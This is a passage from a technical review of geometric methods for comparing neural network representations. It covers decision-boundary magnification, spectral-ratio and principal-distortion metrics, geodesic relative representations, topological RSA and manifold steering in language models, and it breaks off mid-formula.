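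In very wide networks with random weights, the volume element, or magnification, depends only on an input's distance from the origin, so it is unrelated to the task. After networks with 5, 20 or 250 hidden units learned to separate points on either side of a wavy line, magnification was largest near the line, most sharply in the widest network. Magnification also peaked near the boundary along paths between handwritten digits of different classes. In a ResNet-34 that classified small colour photographs with 92% accuracy, it peaked near boundaries at every depth examined, and the contrast grew towards the last layer. Magnification was also high near misplaced boundaries, but it did not peak along paths between correctly classified images of the same class.

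Magnification at decision boundaries is more informative when found in hidden layers than when found with a Fisher metric on the output. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues point out that a classifier's output has to change across a decision boundary to classify points on both sides correctly, so magnification in the output is in some sense unavoidable. Nothing requires a hidden layer to do the same. Networks trained with Barlow Twins, a method that uses no labels, also magnified the boundaries that a simple classifier later drew on their features. Networks trained with SimCLR, another method without labels, showed no clear pattern, possibly because SimCLR normalises the length of its activation vectors, which makes Euclidean distances a poor description of them.

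Apart from the two-dimensional tasks, the evidence is limited to thin slices through image space, mostly linear mixtures of photographs, which don't look like real images. It is also unknown whether magnification helps a network generalise or merely makes it more sensitive to small disturbances.

MSA would detect only part of this effect. In two dimensions, the square root of the product of the generalised eigenvalues gives the ratio of the two networks' magnification, and the quotient of the eigenvalues gives the spectral ratio. MSA measures that network B stretches inputs along a single axis compared with A, but not the resulting threefold increase in area. If a network stretches its inputs across a boundary but not along it, both quantities change. The rich networks seem to have done this, since the sum of their squared stretches rose more clearly at the boundaries than the volume element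 did.

MSA cannot detect expansion that is equal in all directions, even if the amount varies from input to input. For example, a network that sends the input $(x_1,x_2)$ to $e^{x_1}(\cos x_2,\sin x_2)$ magnifies lengths by a factor of $e^{x_1}$ in every direction. From one side of the square to the other, its magnification of lengths grows 7.4-fold and its magnification of areas grows 55-fold. Yet its MSA distance from network A, which copies the inputs, is zero. CKA and Procrustes also ignore scale, but they remove only one factor for the whole representation, whereas the spectral ratio removes a separate factor at every input. The affine-invariant distance would detect the difference, and reporting the volume ratio beside the MSA score would also show it. Such expansion is most likely where several classes meet, which is where Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found the largest volume elements.

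On a one-dimensional manifold, MSA gives every pair of networks with nonzero metrics a distance of zero, because there is only one eigenvalue and its ratio to itself is 1. For example, the two versions of the four-unit code for directions on a circle have a distance of zero, as they should, but so would any other pair of smooth codes for the circle, however unevenly they spread the directions out.

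### Access to the networks and their inputs

Unlike CKA, which requires only a table of activations, MSA requires derivatives, and therefore the network's function or a good approximation to it, as well as a description of the input manifold. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino respond that neuroscience experiments often vary just a few controlled quantities, and that research on the inner workings of AI models often studies similarly simple families of inputs. If a manifold has no explicit description, one can average over samples spread evenly across it. For brain recordings, they propose first fitting a smooth model to densely sampled data. They add that CKA and CCA also estimate averages over a set of inputs, and that MSA took about as long to compute as the alternatives.

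These answers work best for small, controlled tasks, where MSA also has its clearest results. For natural images, the choice of manifold remains a serious restriction. A surface spanned by three photographs covers very few of the ways images can vary, and another three could give a different score. When a model is fitted to recordings, small errors in the activations can also become large errors in the derivatives.

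Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino acknowledge that MSA with a Euclidean pullback describes one hidden layer without accounting for what later layers do with it, so the score may reflect differences that don't affect the output. They add that their evidence is mostly correlational. Changing a network's geometry and observing what happens to its computation would be a stronger test.

Reducing each input to one ratio also discards the eigenvectors, which give the directions of input change that one network stretches most and least relative to the other. Researchers can use these directions to make test images, which is an idea behind the method of principal distortions.

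## Which small changes to an input separate networks best?

When the inputs are images, a researcher can change one slightly in a direction that MSA discards and ask people how visible the change is. Researchers call such a small change a distortion, and they have to calculate which ones to test because there are far too many to try them all. Zhou, Chun and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing neural models using their perceptual discriminability predictions*, estimate that measuring a person's sensitivity to every possible distortion of one image would take thousands of hours.

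### From one network to two

A network's sensitivity to a distortion u is the length that its metric G gives to u:

$$d(u)=\sqrt{u^\top G\,u}.$$

G is the Fisher information matrix with respect to the pixels. When every unit has equal Gaussian noise, G is proportional to JᵀJ, the Euclidean pullback that MSA also uses.

Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, computed the eigenvectors of G with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. These eigen-distortions are the model's predictions of the most and least noticeable changes of a given size. For network B from the stretched-square example, they lie along the first and second axes. If human vision worked like B, a change along the second axis would have to be three times as large as one along the first for a person to notice it. For a photograph, G is too large to store, but the top eigenvector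 can be found by repeatedly multiplying a random image by G and rescaling after each step. Doing the same with G − λ<sub>max</sub>I gives the bottom eigenvector.

To test the predictions, Berardino and colleagues showed people a photograph and a distorted copy, and measured the threshold strength at which people could pick out the distorted copy 75% of the time. For each model, they divided the threshold for the distortion predicted to be least noticeable by the threshold for the one predicted to be most noticeable. A good model should give a large ratio, because it finds the distortions to which people are least and most sensitive. With ten observers and six photographs, the early layers of the image classifier VGG16 gave larger ratios than the deeper ones.

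A second experiment shows that such distortions can separate models that predict human ratings of image quality about equally well. The researchers fitted three models to these ratings. On ratings held back from training, a generic four-layer network reached a correlation of 0.86, a reweighted VGG16 reached 0.84, and a model of the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), which relays signals from the eye to the cortex, reached 0.82. The LGN model had only 12 parameters, compared with 436,908 in the generic network. When 19 observers judged the eigen-distortions, however, the LGN model predicted their sensitivity substantially better than the other two.

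Eigen-distortions are less suitable for comparing two networks. Suppose one network has sensitivities of 3, 2 and 1 along three axes, and another has 3, 1.2 and 1. Their eigen-distortions are identical, although their sensitivities differ along the middle axis. Zhou and colleagues therefore look for the distortions that maximise and minimise the ratio of the two sensitivities, $d_A(u)/d_B(u)$. In this example, the ratio is 1.67 along the middle axis and 1 along the other two. The solutions, called generalised eigen-distortions, are the top and bottom eigenvectors of the same generalised eigenvalue problem that MSA solves.

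Zhou and colleagues used these distortions to compare two autoencoders for handwritten digits, one trained with a penalty that favoured sparse weights and the other with a penalty that favoured smooth weights. For each of 200 digits, participants saw the original and two distorted versions, and chose the more noticeable distortion. There were only two participants, and their choices favoured the sparse autoencoder on 78% and 80% of the digits.

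This procedure can decide between two models with a single judgement per image, but the decision can be wrong. On the stretched square, network A predicts that equal changes along the two axes are equally noticeable, and B predicts that a change along the first axis is three times as noticeable. A person whose vision matched A exactly would choose between the axes at random, but someone 1.2 times as sensitive along the first axis would tend to choose that axis. This would count in favour of B, although the person's ratio of 1.2 is much closer to A's ratio of 1 than to B's ratio of 3. To avoid this error, a researcher has to measure the person's ratio and needs a scale on which to compare it with the models' ratios.

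### Placing many networks on one line

Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, derive such a scale from the two-network method. Finding the largest and smallest values of $d_A/d_B$ is the same as choosing two distortions u and v that maximise

$$\left|\log\frac{d_A(u)}{d_B(u)}-\log\frac{d_A(v)}{d_B(v)}\right|.$$

The four logarithms can be regrouped by network instead of by distortion:

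$$m_{u,v}(A,B)=\left|\log\frac{d_A(u)}{d_A(v)}-\log\frac{d_B(u)}{d_B(v)}\right|.$$

For fixed u and v, each network has a single number, $r=\log\,(d(u)/d(v))$, which is positive if the network is more sensitive to u and negative if it is more sensitive to v. The distance m between two networks is the absolute difference between their values of r. It obeys the triangle inequality because it is a distance along a line. Multiplying all of a network's sensitivities by the same factor does not change m, and the networks' units do not need to correspond.

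With N networks, Feather and colleagues choose the u and v that spread these numbers out as much as possible. They maximise the sum of squared distances over all pairs, which is proportional to the variance:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(r_n-r_k)^2=2N\sum_{n=1}^{N}(r_n-\bar r)^2.$$

They call the solutions principal distortions, by analogy with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a cloud of points varies most.

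For two networks, the maximum has a simple formula. The squared ratio of sensitivities,

$$\frac{d_A(u)^2}{d_B(u)^2}=\frac{u^\top G_A\,u}{u^\top G_B\,u},$$

always lies between the smallest and largest generalised eigenvalues, and reaches them at the corresponding eigenvectors. Taking logarithms and halving them to undo the square gives

$$m_{\max}=\tfrac12\log\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}},\qquad d_{\mathrm{SR}}=1-\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\max}}}=1-e^{-m_{\max}}.$$

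MSA's spectral ratio distance at an input is therefore 1 − e<sup>−m</sup>, where m is this maximum. For the stretched square, the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, so m is ½ log 9, or 1.10, and the distance is 1 − e<sup>−1.10</sup>, or 0.67, as before.

Both methods measure the same difference between networks at a single input, but they usually search different sets of directions. MSA considers only changes along a chosen manifold, such as a two-dimensional surface of images, whereas principal distortions can change every pixel independently. The maximum difference over all pixel changes is at least as large as the maximum along the manifold, and can be much larger if the networks differ mainly in their sensitivity to changes that rarely occur in natural images.

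The method also works with more than two networks. If we add the third network from earlier, which stretches the first axis one and a half times, the principal distortions are still the two axes. They place A at 0, the third network at 0.41 and B at 1.10.

But a single line cannot capture every difference between networks. Suppose a fourth network triples lengths along the diagonal of the square and leaves them unchanged perpendicular to it. This network is equally sensitive to the two axes, so these distortions place it at 0 with A, although its MSA distance from A is 0.67. If the fourth network were included when choosing the distortions, the pair would be different, but with many networks any single pair is a compromise among them.

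Feather and colleagues justify the metric partly by its relation to a Fisher–Rao distance. If each metric is treated as the covariance matrix of a Gaussian distribution, the Fisher–Rao distance between the two distributions is, up to a constant, the affine-invariant distance that could also replace the spectral ratio in MSA. Removing differences in overall scale leaves

$$\gamma=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(\log\lambda_i-\overline{\log\lambda}\big)^2},$$

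where K is the number of input dimensions. With two dimensions, γ is exactly √2 times m<sub>max</sub>. With more, it can be anywhere from √2 to about √K times m<sub>max</sub>, because m<sub>max</sub> depends only on the two extreme eigenvalues. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, for which √K is 388. The relation therefore explains where the metric comes from, but m<sub>max</sub> is a poor estimate of the full distance between two image networks. Feather and colleagues suggest using more than two distortions to capture more of the difference, as one would use further principal components.

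### How many distortions must people judge?

The main practical advantage of principal distortions is that their number does not grow with the number of networks:

| Method | Distortions per image for N networks | 4 networks | 26 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-distortions | 2N | 8 | 52 |
| Generalised eigen-distortions | N(N − 1) | 12 | 650 |
| Principal distortions | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Feather and colleagues give the number of distortions in the generalised method as N(N + 1) for N networks, but two distortions for each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs make N(N − 1). Zhou and colleagues also proposed a less computationally demanding version that compares each network with the average of all the networks, but had not tested it.

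Two distortions may not be enough to find the best network, since several networks can lie equally close to the human value. Feather and colleagues propose discarding the networks far from that value and computing two new distortions for the rest. If each round halved the number of networks, 16 networks would require four rounds, or eight distortions per image.

### Four models of early vision

The first test used the LGN model and three simpler versions of it. The simplest, LN, filters the image and discards negative responses. LG also adjusts for local brightness, and LGG adjusts for both local brightness and local contrast. The full model adds a second channel, with one channel responding to light increments and the other to decrements. The principal distortions of a photograph separated the four models clearly, while two random distortions gave all of them similar log ratios.

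Feather and colleagues then compared the models with human vision by looking at the images. For each model, they scaled the two distortions until the model was equally sensitive to both. If the model matches human vision, the two distortions should look equally strong. Only one distortion was visible with the scaling for LG, and only the other was visible with the scaling for LGG. Both were visible with the scalings for LN and the full model, which suggests that these two models are closest to human vision.

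The researchers call this consistent with the earlier eigen-distortion experiments, in which the full model did best. The full model's result is consistent, but LN's is harder to reconcile, because Berardino and colleagues found that predictions improved as they added components, which made LN the weakest of the four models. A pair of distortions tests only one ratio at one image, and a poor model can match it by chance.

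### AlexNet and ResNet50

In larger tests on two image classifiers, Feather and colleagues treated seven layers of AlexNet and six of ResNet50 as separate representations and computed principal distortions for 100 photographs. They started from two arbitrary distortions and improved them by gradient ascent on the variance, keeping their size fixed. Each step requires only the products of the metrics with the two distortions.

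The distortions separated the layers by architecture. AlexNet was more sensitive to the distortion concentrated in textured or high-contrast parts of the image, and ResNet50 to the one concentrated in smooth parts, such as a plain sky. The two networks' early layers were closer together than their late ones. The pattern held across the photographs and when the researchers trained each architecture from three random starting points. As far as they knew, nobody had described this difference before.

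Feather and colleagues tested whether the networks differed in their sensitivity to objects rather than to detail, since the main object in a photograph often has more detail than the background. They blurred either the object or the background in 72 images. AlexNet's distortion moved towards whichever part remained sharp, and ResNet50's moved towards the blurred part. The difference between the networks therefore depends mainly on detail and not on what is in the foreground. The distortions were harder to interpret on an image filled with texture.

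AlexNet's distortion also changed AlexNet's predicted class more often than ResNet50's, and the reverse held for the other distortion. The largest distortions in this test had a length of 1. Spread over an image's 150,528 values, that is a typical change of about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. The local metric thus predicted differences in behaviour for small but finite changes.

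The method also separated two more recent architectures: EfficientNet, which is a convolutional network, and a vision transformer, which divides an image into square patches. The transformer was more sensitive to a distortion containing a grid that matched its patches, so in this case the distortion reflects a feature of the design.

The size of the separation is less reliable than the pattern. The last ResNet50 layer in the comparison has 2,048 units, so at least 148,480 independent directions of change in a 224 by 224 image leave it unaffected to first order. If another layer responds to one of these directions, the log ratio can grow without limit, so the variance has no finite maximum. MSA has a similar problem when one network collapses a direction. Feather and colleagues report no problems with the optimisation and suggest damping the metrics if any arise. But their search for these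 networks ran for a fixed 2,500 steps, so the separation they found may depend partly on when the search stopped.

### Does architecture or training matter more?

Adding differently trained networks shows whether training affects local sensitivity more than architecture does. Feather and colleagues did this with two training methods. For each method, they compared 26 layers: the original 13, and the same 13 from versions of AlexNet and ResNet50 trained with that method.

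The principal distortions looked much the same as before for a set of networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose content is intact but whose surface detail comes from unrelated textures. They still separated the networks by architecture. Both versions of AlexNet were more sensitive to changes in detailed regions, and both versions of ResNet50 to changes in smooth ones. One might have expected the distortions to change, because training on these images makes a classifier rely less on texture and more on shape, and AlexNet and ResNet50 differ in their sensitivity to textured regions.

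The other set had undergone adversarial training, in which each step slightly distorts images so that the network misclassifies them, then trains it to classify the distorted images correctly. Here the principal distortions separated the networks by training method. Most layers of the standard networks were more sensitive to what looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained ones were more sensitive to smooth patches of colour and shading around edges. This makes sense because adversarial training directly penalises sensitivity to small changes, whereas training on stylised images changes only which features predict the class.

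Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training dramatically changes the local geometry and that stylised training does not. The evidence doesn't establish the claim about stylised training. Principal distortions reflect the largest difference within a set of networks, so stylised training could have a smaller effect that doesn't alter them. *Differentiating image representations in terms of their local geometry* (Lipshutz, Feather and colleagues, 2025) describes the result more cautiously, as a change that is small relative to the effect of architecture. Likewise, the adversarial comparison doesn't show that the two architectures became alike. Computing distortions separately for the standard and stylised versions of one architecture would test the effect of stylised training directly.

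### Do people share the networks' sensitivities?

It would be straightforward to measure how people compare with the networks. An experimenter could vary the relative strengths of the two distortions until an observer could not tell which image looked more distorted. Those strengths would give the observer's log ratio, which the experimenter could place on the same line as the networks'. Feather and colleagues describe this experiment but did not run it, and Lipshutz and colleagues still list it as future work. The evidence from human observers therefore concerns the two earlier methods, while the only evidence for principal distortions is the visual inspection of the early-vision models.

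*MAME* (2025), a later work on human perception, instead uses people's responses to guide a search for images that differ physically but look the same. It points out that experiments with eigen-distortions and principal distortions usually test only a few directions, chosen by analysing the models. If people are unusually sensitive in a direction on which all the models agree, principal distortions are unlikely to reveal that sensitivity.

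Some indirect evidence supports using a network's Jacobian, J, to predict what people notice. In *JLD*, Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026) used JᵀJ to measure how strongly changes in an early layer of DINOv2-S, a vision network trained without human judgements, affect the network's output. They averaged JᵀJ over 100 photographs and kept the 64 most influential of the layer's 384 directions. On a standard set of distorted images, distances along these directions had a rank correlation of 0.850 with human ratings, compared with 0.784 when all 384 directions counted equally. The distortions, such as blur and compression, were plainly visible, so sensitivity to small changes can be informative about larger ones. But the researchers used a single average metric and did not look for distortions on which networks disagree.

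### Noise and distant inputs

The principal distortion experiments assume equal Gaussian noise. For a brain, this assumption can be wrong in ways that change the result. Zhou and colleagues describe two model populations with the same average responses but different noise. Linear CKA does not distinguish them, although they predict very different abilities to tell stimuli apart. A Fisher metric that assumed equal noise for both would not distinguish them either.

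Feather and colleagues also applied their method to two models of colour vision that differ only in their noise. One assumes Gaussian noise, and the other Poisson noise, whose variance grows with the response. The Gaussian model's predictions differed from classic measurements of human colour discrimination mainly for purples and reds, and the Poisson model's mainly for greens and yellows. A model that combined both kinds of noise fitted the measurements better than either. They accept that Poisson noise, or noise estimated from recordings, would be more realistic for the brain.

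A more fundamental limit is that the Fisher metric at an image describes only the image's immediate surroundings. Consider one unit whose average response to a position x between −1 and 1 is x, and another whose average response is |x|. With equal noise, both have the same Fisher information everywhere except at 0, where the second has a kink. But the second unit cannot distinguish −0.5 from 0.5, because its average response to both is the same. Small distortions around any position other than 0 would not separate the two units.

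*A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (Azeglio, Laquitaine and colleagues, 2026) extends the Fisher metric to cover coarse distinctions between stimuli as well as fine ones. The new metric adds up the Fisher information computed after blurring the stimulus with increasing amounts of Gaussian noise. At high levels of blur, only differences between distant stimuli remain. The total is larger for a unit that responds differently to positive and negative stimuli than for one that responds symmetrically. The average trace of the new metric is exactly twice the mutual information between stimulus and response.

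They also warn that small distortions can be misleading in models fitted to brain recordings. Natural images vary mainly in certain directions, so the recordings provide little information about the others. The Fisher metric can still be large in those other directions, in which case the most noticeable distortion reflects the fitted model more than the brain. Artificial networks don't have this fitting error, because their response to any image can be computed exactly. The multi-scale metric reduces the problem by giving more weight to variations that occur in natural images, but it requires a diffusion model trained on those images, and its value depends on which images the researcher includes.

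## Do distances along a curved representation match across networks?

A metric at one input measures only the effect of small changes to that input. Comparing how two networks relate distant inputs therefore requires measuring lengths along paths between the inputs, and the result depends on the path chosen.

### Straight lines and arcs

Suppose a network represents the twelve months as equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1, with January and July at opposite points. The straight line between them has length 2 and passes through the centre of the circle, an activation that no month produces. The path along the circle has length π, or about 3.14. For neighbouring months, the two distances are almost equal, at 0.518 in a straight line and 0.524 along the circle. Along the circle, July is therefore six times as far from January as February is, but in a straight line it is only 3.9 times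 as far.

A geodesic avoids the centre if the researcher allows only paths along the circle. If paths can go anywhere in the plane, it avoids the centre only when the metric makes steps near the centre long, which a pullback metric does not always do. In *Only Bayes should learn a manifold* (2018), geodesics in ordinary autoencoders, which have no model of uncertainty, were almost straight lines and crossed holes in the data.

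### Describing inputs by their distances to anchors

In 2023, Luca Moschella and colleagues introduced relative representations, which describe each input by its cosine similarity to a fixed set of other inputs, called anchors. The description has one number per anchor, so two networks' descriptions can be compared even if their units do not correspond. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) connected the encoder of one autoencoder to the decoder of another, and the error was 5 to 35 times lower with relative representations than with raw activations.

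But cosine similarity depends on how a network scales its units. For the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1) of the square, it is 0 in network A and 0.8 in network B, which stretches the first axis threefold. Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, replace it with a path length:

1. Choose the anchor inputs and compute their activations in both networks.
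2. Choose an output space and a metric on it. The function D from activations to outputs can be the network's own later layers or a small network trained on top of its activations.
3. For an input with activation z and an anchor with activation a, place N + 1 equally spaced points $\gamma_0,\dots,\gamma_N$ on the straight line from z to a. Apply D to each point and add up the distances between successive outputs.
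4. List the resulting lengths, one per anchor. This list is the input's relative geodesic representation.

The third step approximates the length under the pullback metric G of a straight path, not of the shortest one, because finding a geodesic for every input and anchor would be too slow. A related quantity is the path's energy E, which is easier to minimise numerically. With t running from 0 to 1 along the path,

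$$L=\int_0^1\sqrt{\dot\gamma^\top G\,\dot\gamma}\;dt,\qquad E=\tfrac12\int_0^1\dot\gamma^\top G\,\dot\gamma\;dt,\qquad d^2\le L^2\le 2E,$$

where d is the geodesic distance. Yu and colleagues mainly use L in their experiments, because E also depends on how fast the path moves at each point.

To check the approximation, they compared straight-line energies with those of numerically optimised paths for 100 handwritten digits and 100 small photographs. The rank correlations were 0.99 and 1.00. Straight lines therefore order the distances almost exactly as the optimised paths do, but neither kind of path need stay near the data. These were ordinary autoencoders, whose geodesics tend to be nearly straight anyway. On the circle of months, if D copied the activations unchanged, the method would give the distance from January to July as 2, not π.

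The approximation also limits the method's invariance. A linear map keeps straight lines straight, so the approximate lengths match in networks A and B if B's later layers undo the stretch. But a nonlinear change of coordinates can turn a straight line into a curve, so the approximate lengths can differ even when the true geodesic distances agree.

### Retrieval and stitching

The first experiments used pairs of autoencoders trained from different random starting weights on digits, pictures of clothing or small photographs. For each of 10,000 test images, Yu and colleagues used its representation in one network to search for the same image in the other. They measured accuracy by mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the correct image comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. Path lengths scored higher than cosine similarity and than linear or orthogonal maps fitted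 to the anchors. In a test of running time, the score rose from 0.35 with five anchors to 0.84 with ten and 0.998 with fifty.

They then stitched the networks together, connecting the first part of one to the last part of another. They used five anchors to guess which activations corresponded, then fitted a linear map to those guesses. The stitched autoencoders reproduced images almost perfectly, while the baselines did not.

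Two good autoencoders both reproduce the input image, so the decoded ends of each path are nearly the same in both, even if their hidden layers are very different. This makes these results less surprising.

A harder test used four pretrained image networks: ResNet-50, two vision transformers and DINOv2. Yu and colleagues trained small networks on top of their activations and tried three output metrics. The first was Euclidean distance between class logits. The second was the angle between activation vectors in a network trained to recognise each individual image, a method called Diet. The third was the Fisher–Rao distance between class probabilities. For stitching, they trained a classifier on one network's relative representation and applied it unchanged to another's. Each cell gives the retrieval score and then the stitching accuracy, averaged over pairs of networks:

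| Images | Cosine similarity | Euclidean, logits | Angle, Diet | Fisher–Rao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.13, 90.7% | 0.05, 95.5% | 0.39, 91.5% | 0.01, 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (broad classes) | 0.17, 77.5% | 0.11, 87.4% | 0.45, 77.5% | 0.02, 89.4% |
| ImageNet | 0.22, 54.9% | 0.41, 50.1% | 0.57, 47.9% | 0.08, 62.3% |
| CUB (birds) | 0.14, 53.1% | 0.28, 59.5% | 0.52, 55.9% | 0.21, 72.9% |
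| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.07, 38.4% | 0.03, 59.0% | 0.31, 41.6% | 0.03, 62.5% |

On every dataset, the Diet version was best at retrieval and the Fisher–Rao version was best at stitching. In a test that included text encoders, the Diet version also had a higher average retrieval score than cosine similarity, 0.41 against 0.30. Path lengths took longer to compute, however. With 500 anchors on the bird images, they took about 20 seconds, while cosine similarity took 0.2 seconds.

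### Why the Fisher metric is not the default

Yu and colleagues call Fisher information perhaps the most natural choice for a classifier, but use the Euclidean and angular metrics in their main experiments. They suspect that the Fisher version retrieves images poorly because of neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier to give all inputs of one class nearly the same final activations. The Fisher–Rao distance between two confidently classified images of cats is then close to zero, so the distances to the anchors identify the class but not the image.

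The Fisher version's CIFAR-10 score of 0.012 fits this explanation. With 1,000 test images per class, a representation that encoded only the class would rank the correct image randomly among them, for an average score of about 0.0075. Euclidean distance between logits preserves more of the differences within a class, because logits can keep growing after the probabilities have almost stopped changing.

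The same property makes the Fisher version good at stitching, where only the class matters. The comparison with cosine similarity favours it, because the logit and Fisher versions rely on small networks trained on class labels, which cosine similarity does not use. High stitching accuracy shows that the activations contain class information, but not that they share a geometry.

The path may also matter less than the choice of output. The number of steps along the path made little difference on the bird images, although using several seemed to help. With a single step, the method measures only the distance between two outputs. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* takes this simpler approach for language models and describes each prompt by its Fisher–Rao distances to anchor prompts.

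### Keeping neighbourhoods and discounting distances

Topological RSA does not require a decoder. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, start from the usual RSA table of distances between inputs. They set every distance below a threshold l to 0 and every distance above a threshold u to 1, and rescale those between:

$$g(d)=\min\!\left(1,\;\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{d-l}{u-l}\right)\right).$$

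Small distances are discounted because they are often measurement noise. Large distances matter less because, once a later stage can reliably tell two inputs apart, moving them farther apart changes little.

A second version estimates geodesic distances by linking every pair of inputs closer than u and finding the shortest route through the links. With eight inputs evenly spaced around the unit circle and links only between neighbours, the route between opposite points has length 3.06 before rescaling, close to the arc length of π. With four inputs, the length is 2.83. Unlike the straight-line distance between the two points, the estimate therefore depends on which other inputs the researcher includes.

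This version is sensitive to differences that ordinary RSA barely detects. In a constructed example, a figure-8 loop either crosses itself or narrowly misses doing so. Few straight-line distances differ between the two cases, but the crossing shortens the path along the loop between many pairs of points.

On real data, topological RSA gave no gain in accuracy. Lin and Kriegeskorte used brain scans of 24 people viewing 62 images, and tried to identify which of eight visual regions a distance table came from by comparing it with tables from the other people. The best thresholds were at the 40th and 65th percentiles of the distances, but versions that emphasised topology did not differ significantly from those that kept more of the exact distances. When they tried to identify layers across ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier, the two kinds of table again did about equally well with little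 noise, but those that kept more of the exact distances did better with more noise. The results suggest that the middle range of distances is enough to identify a region or layer.

Discarding exact distances can also remove important information. A brain may represent some orientations of a line more precisely than others, but a purely topological description would miss this difference because evenly and unevenly spaced codes both form a circle.

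### Does behaviour follow the curve?

A curved representation might be a by-product that the network does not use. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this mainly in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each possible answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the square roots of the output probabilities, so lengths along it are proportional to Fisher lengths.

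They then moved the activation from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. At 50 points on the way, they measured how far the output was from the curve of normal outputs, using −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), and added up the results:

| Answers | Correlation with output distances: curve | Correlation: straight line | Departure from normal outputs: curve | Departure: straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
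| weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Both curves pass through the answers in the same order, so distances along both grow with the number of answers passed. Distances along any two curves that pass through the ages 10 to 100 in order, with fairly even spacing, would correlate almost perfectly.

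The interventions are more informative. Moving the activation along the curve shifted probability from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, while moving it in a straight line made probability jump between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated tokens more probable than any day. But the straight-line intervention replaced the entire activation, while the curved one replaced only its 64 main components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. This difference may explain some of the curve's advantage.

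A reverse test avoids that problem. Starting from a straight line, Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would make the outputs follow their normal curve. The resulting paths bent towards the activation curve. For weekdays, the activation curve explained 77% of the variation in these paths, compared with 42% for a straight line. For ages, it explained 47%, compared with 24% for a straight line.

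However, a model does not use the curve for every task. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B which of two numbers was larger. Its activations for numbers lay on a curve, but changing them along a single straight direction was enough to change its answer predictably. For this task, position along that direction matters more than distance along the curve.

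### Do different networks share a manifold?

Wurgaft and colleagues studied each network on its own. Comparing distances across networks also requires assuming that networks trained on similar data learn different coordinates for the same manifold. Yu and colleagues state this assumption explicitly.

For generative models, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, prove what follows if this is exactly true. Suppose two smooth, one-to-one decoders $f_a$ and $f_b$ produce the same set of outputs. Then $T=f_b^{-1}\circ f_a$ converts one model's coordinates into the other's, and geodesic distances agree:

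$$d_a(z_1,z_2)=d_b\big(T(z_1),T(z_2)\big).$$

Both sides measure the same path through the outputs. But the theorem assumes that the two sets of outputs are the same, so it cannot be evidence that real networks share a manifold.

Yu and colleagues concede that the assumption that networks have identical manifolds may be too strong, and suggest assuming that the manifolds match up to a bounded distortion. Researchers can test this weaker assumption only if they fix the bound in advance, because any two representations that keep a finite set of inputs distinct match up to some finite distortion.

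Networks that learn from similar text should represent some concepts, such as the months of the year, along similar curves. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months occur together in text depends mainly on the interval between them. They prove that this symmetry arranges the months in a circle in word-embedding models, which represent each word as a list of numbers.

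Other evidence suggests that the assumption does not hold in general. The rich and lazy networks that Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino compared solved the same task but stretched the inputs differently in their hidden layers. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether the vectors that language models first assign to tokens form a smooth surface, or manifold. On a gently curved surface of dimension k, the number of tokens within a small radius r of a given token grows roughly as rᵏ. In all four models, the exponent changed abruptly around some tokens, which implies either sharp curvature or no manifold. These irregularities differed significantly between two models with identical sets of tokens. This result concerns only the first layer and does not rule out smooth curves for months or numbers in later layers.

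The assumption would fail for the months if one network arranged them in a circle and another along an open line. December and January would be one step apart in the first and eleven in the second, and no single rescaling could make the two networks' distances agree for every pair of months. The assumption would also fail if the two representations had different numbers of dimensions around the same inputs. A test would have to measure lengths within the hidden layers, because decoders trained on the same labels can by themselves make distances agree. Comparing retrained copies of one network could show how much distortion to allow.

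## Can a whole representation be treated as one point in a curved space?

In the curved spaces described so far, each point is a single input or the activation vector it produces. We can also treat a whole representation as one point, so that each network, layer or stage of training has a position in a space of representations. The curvature is then a property of that space, and we can't infer from it whether the activations lie on a curved surface.

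Researchers place representations in a common space by summarising each one as a matrix. Networks that receive the same inputs have Gram matrices of the same size, with one row and one column per input. A covariance matrix, which has one row and one column per unit, describes how much each unit varies over the inputs and how pairs of units vary together. Both kinds of matrix are positive semidefinite, meaning they have no negative eigenvalues.

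The space of positive semidefinite matrices has no single correct metric. The arccosine of CKA, for example, is the length of an arc on a sphere of normalised Gram matrices. Two other distances have closer links to information geometry.

### The affine-invariant distance

Shahbazi, Shirali and colleagues (2020), in *Using distance on the Riemannian manifold to compare representations*, proposed comparing two Gram matrices K and L by

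$$d_{\mathrm{AI}}(K,L)=\sqrt{\sum_i(\log\lambda_i)^2},$$

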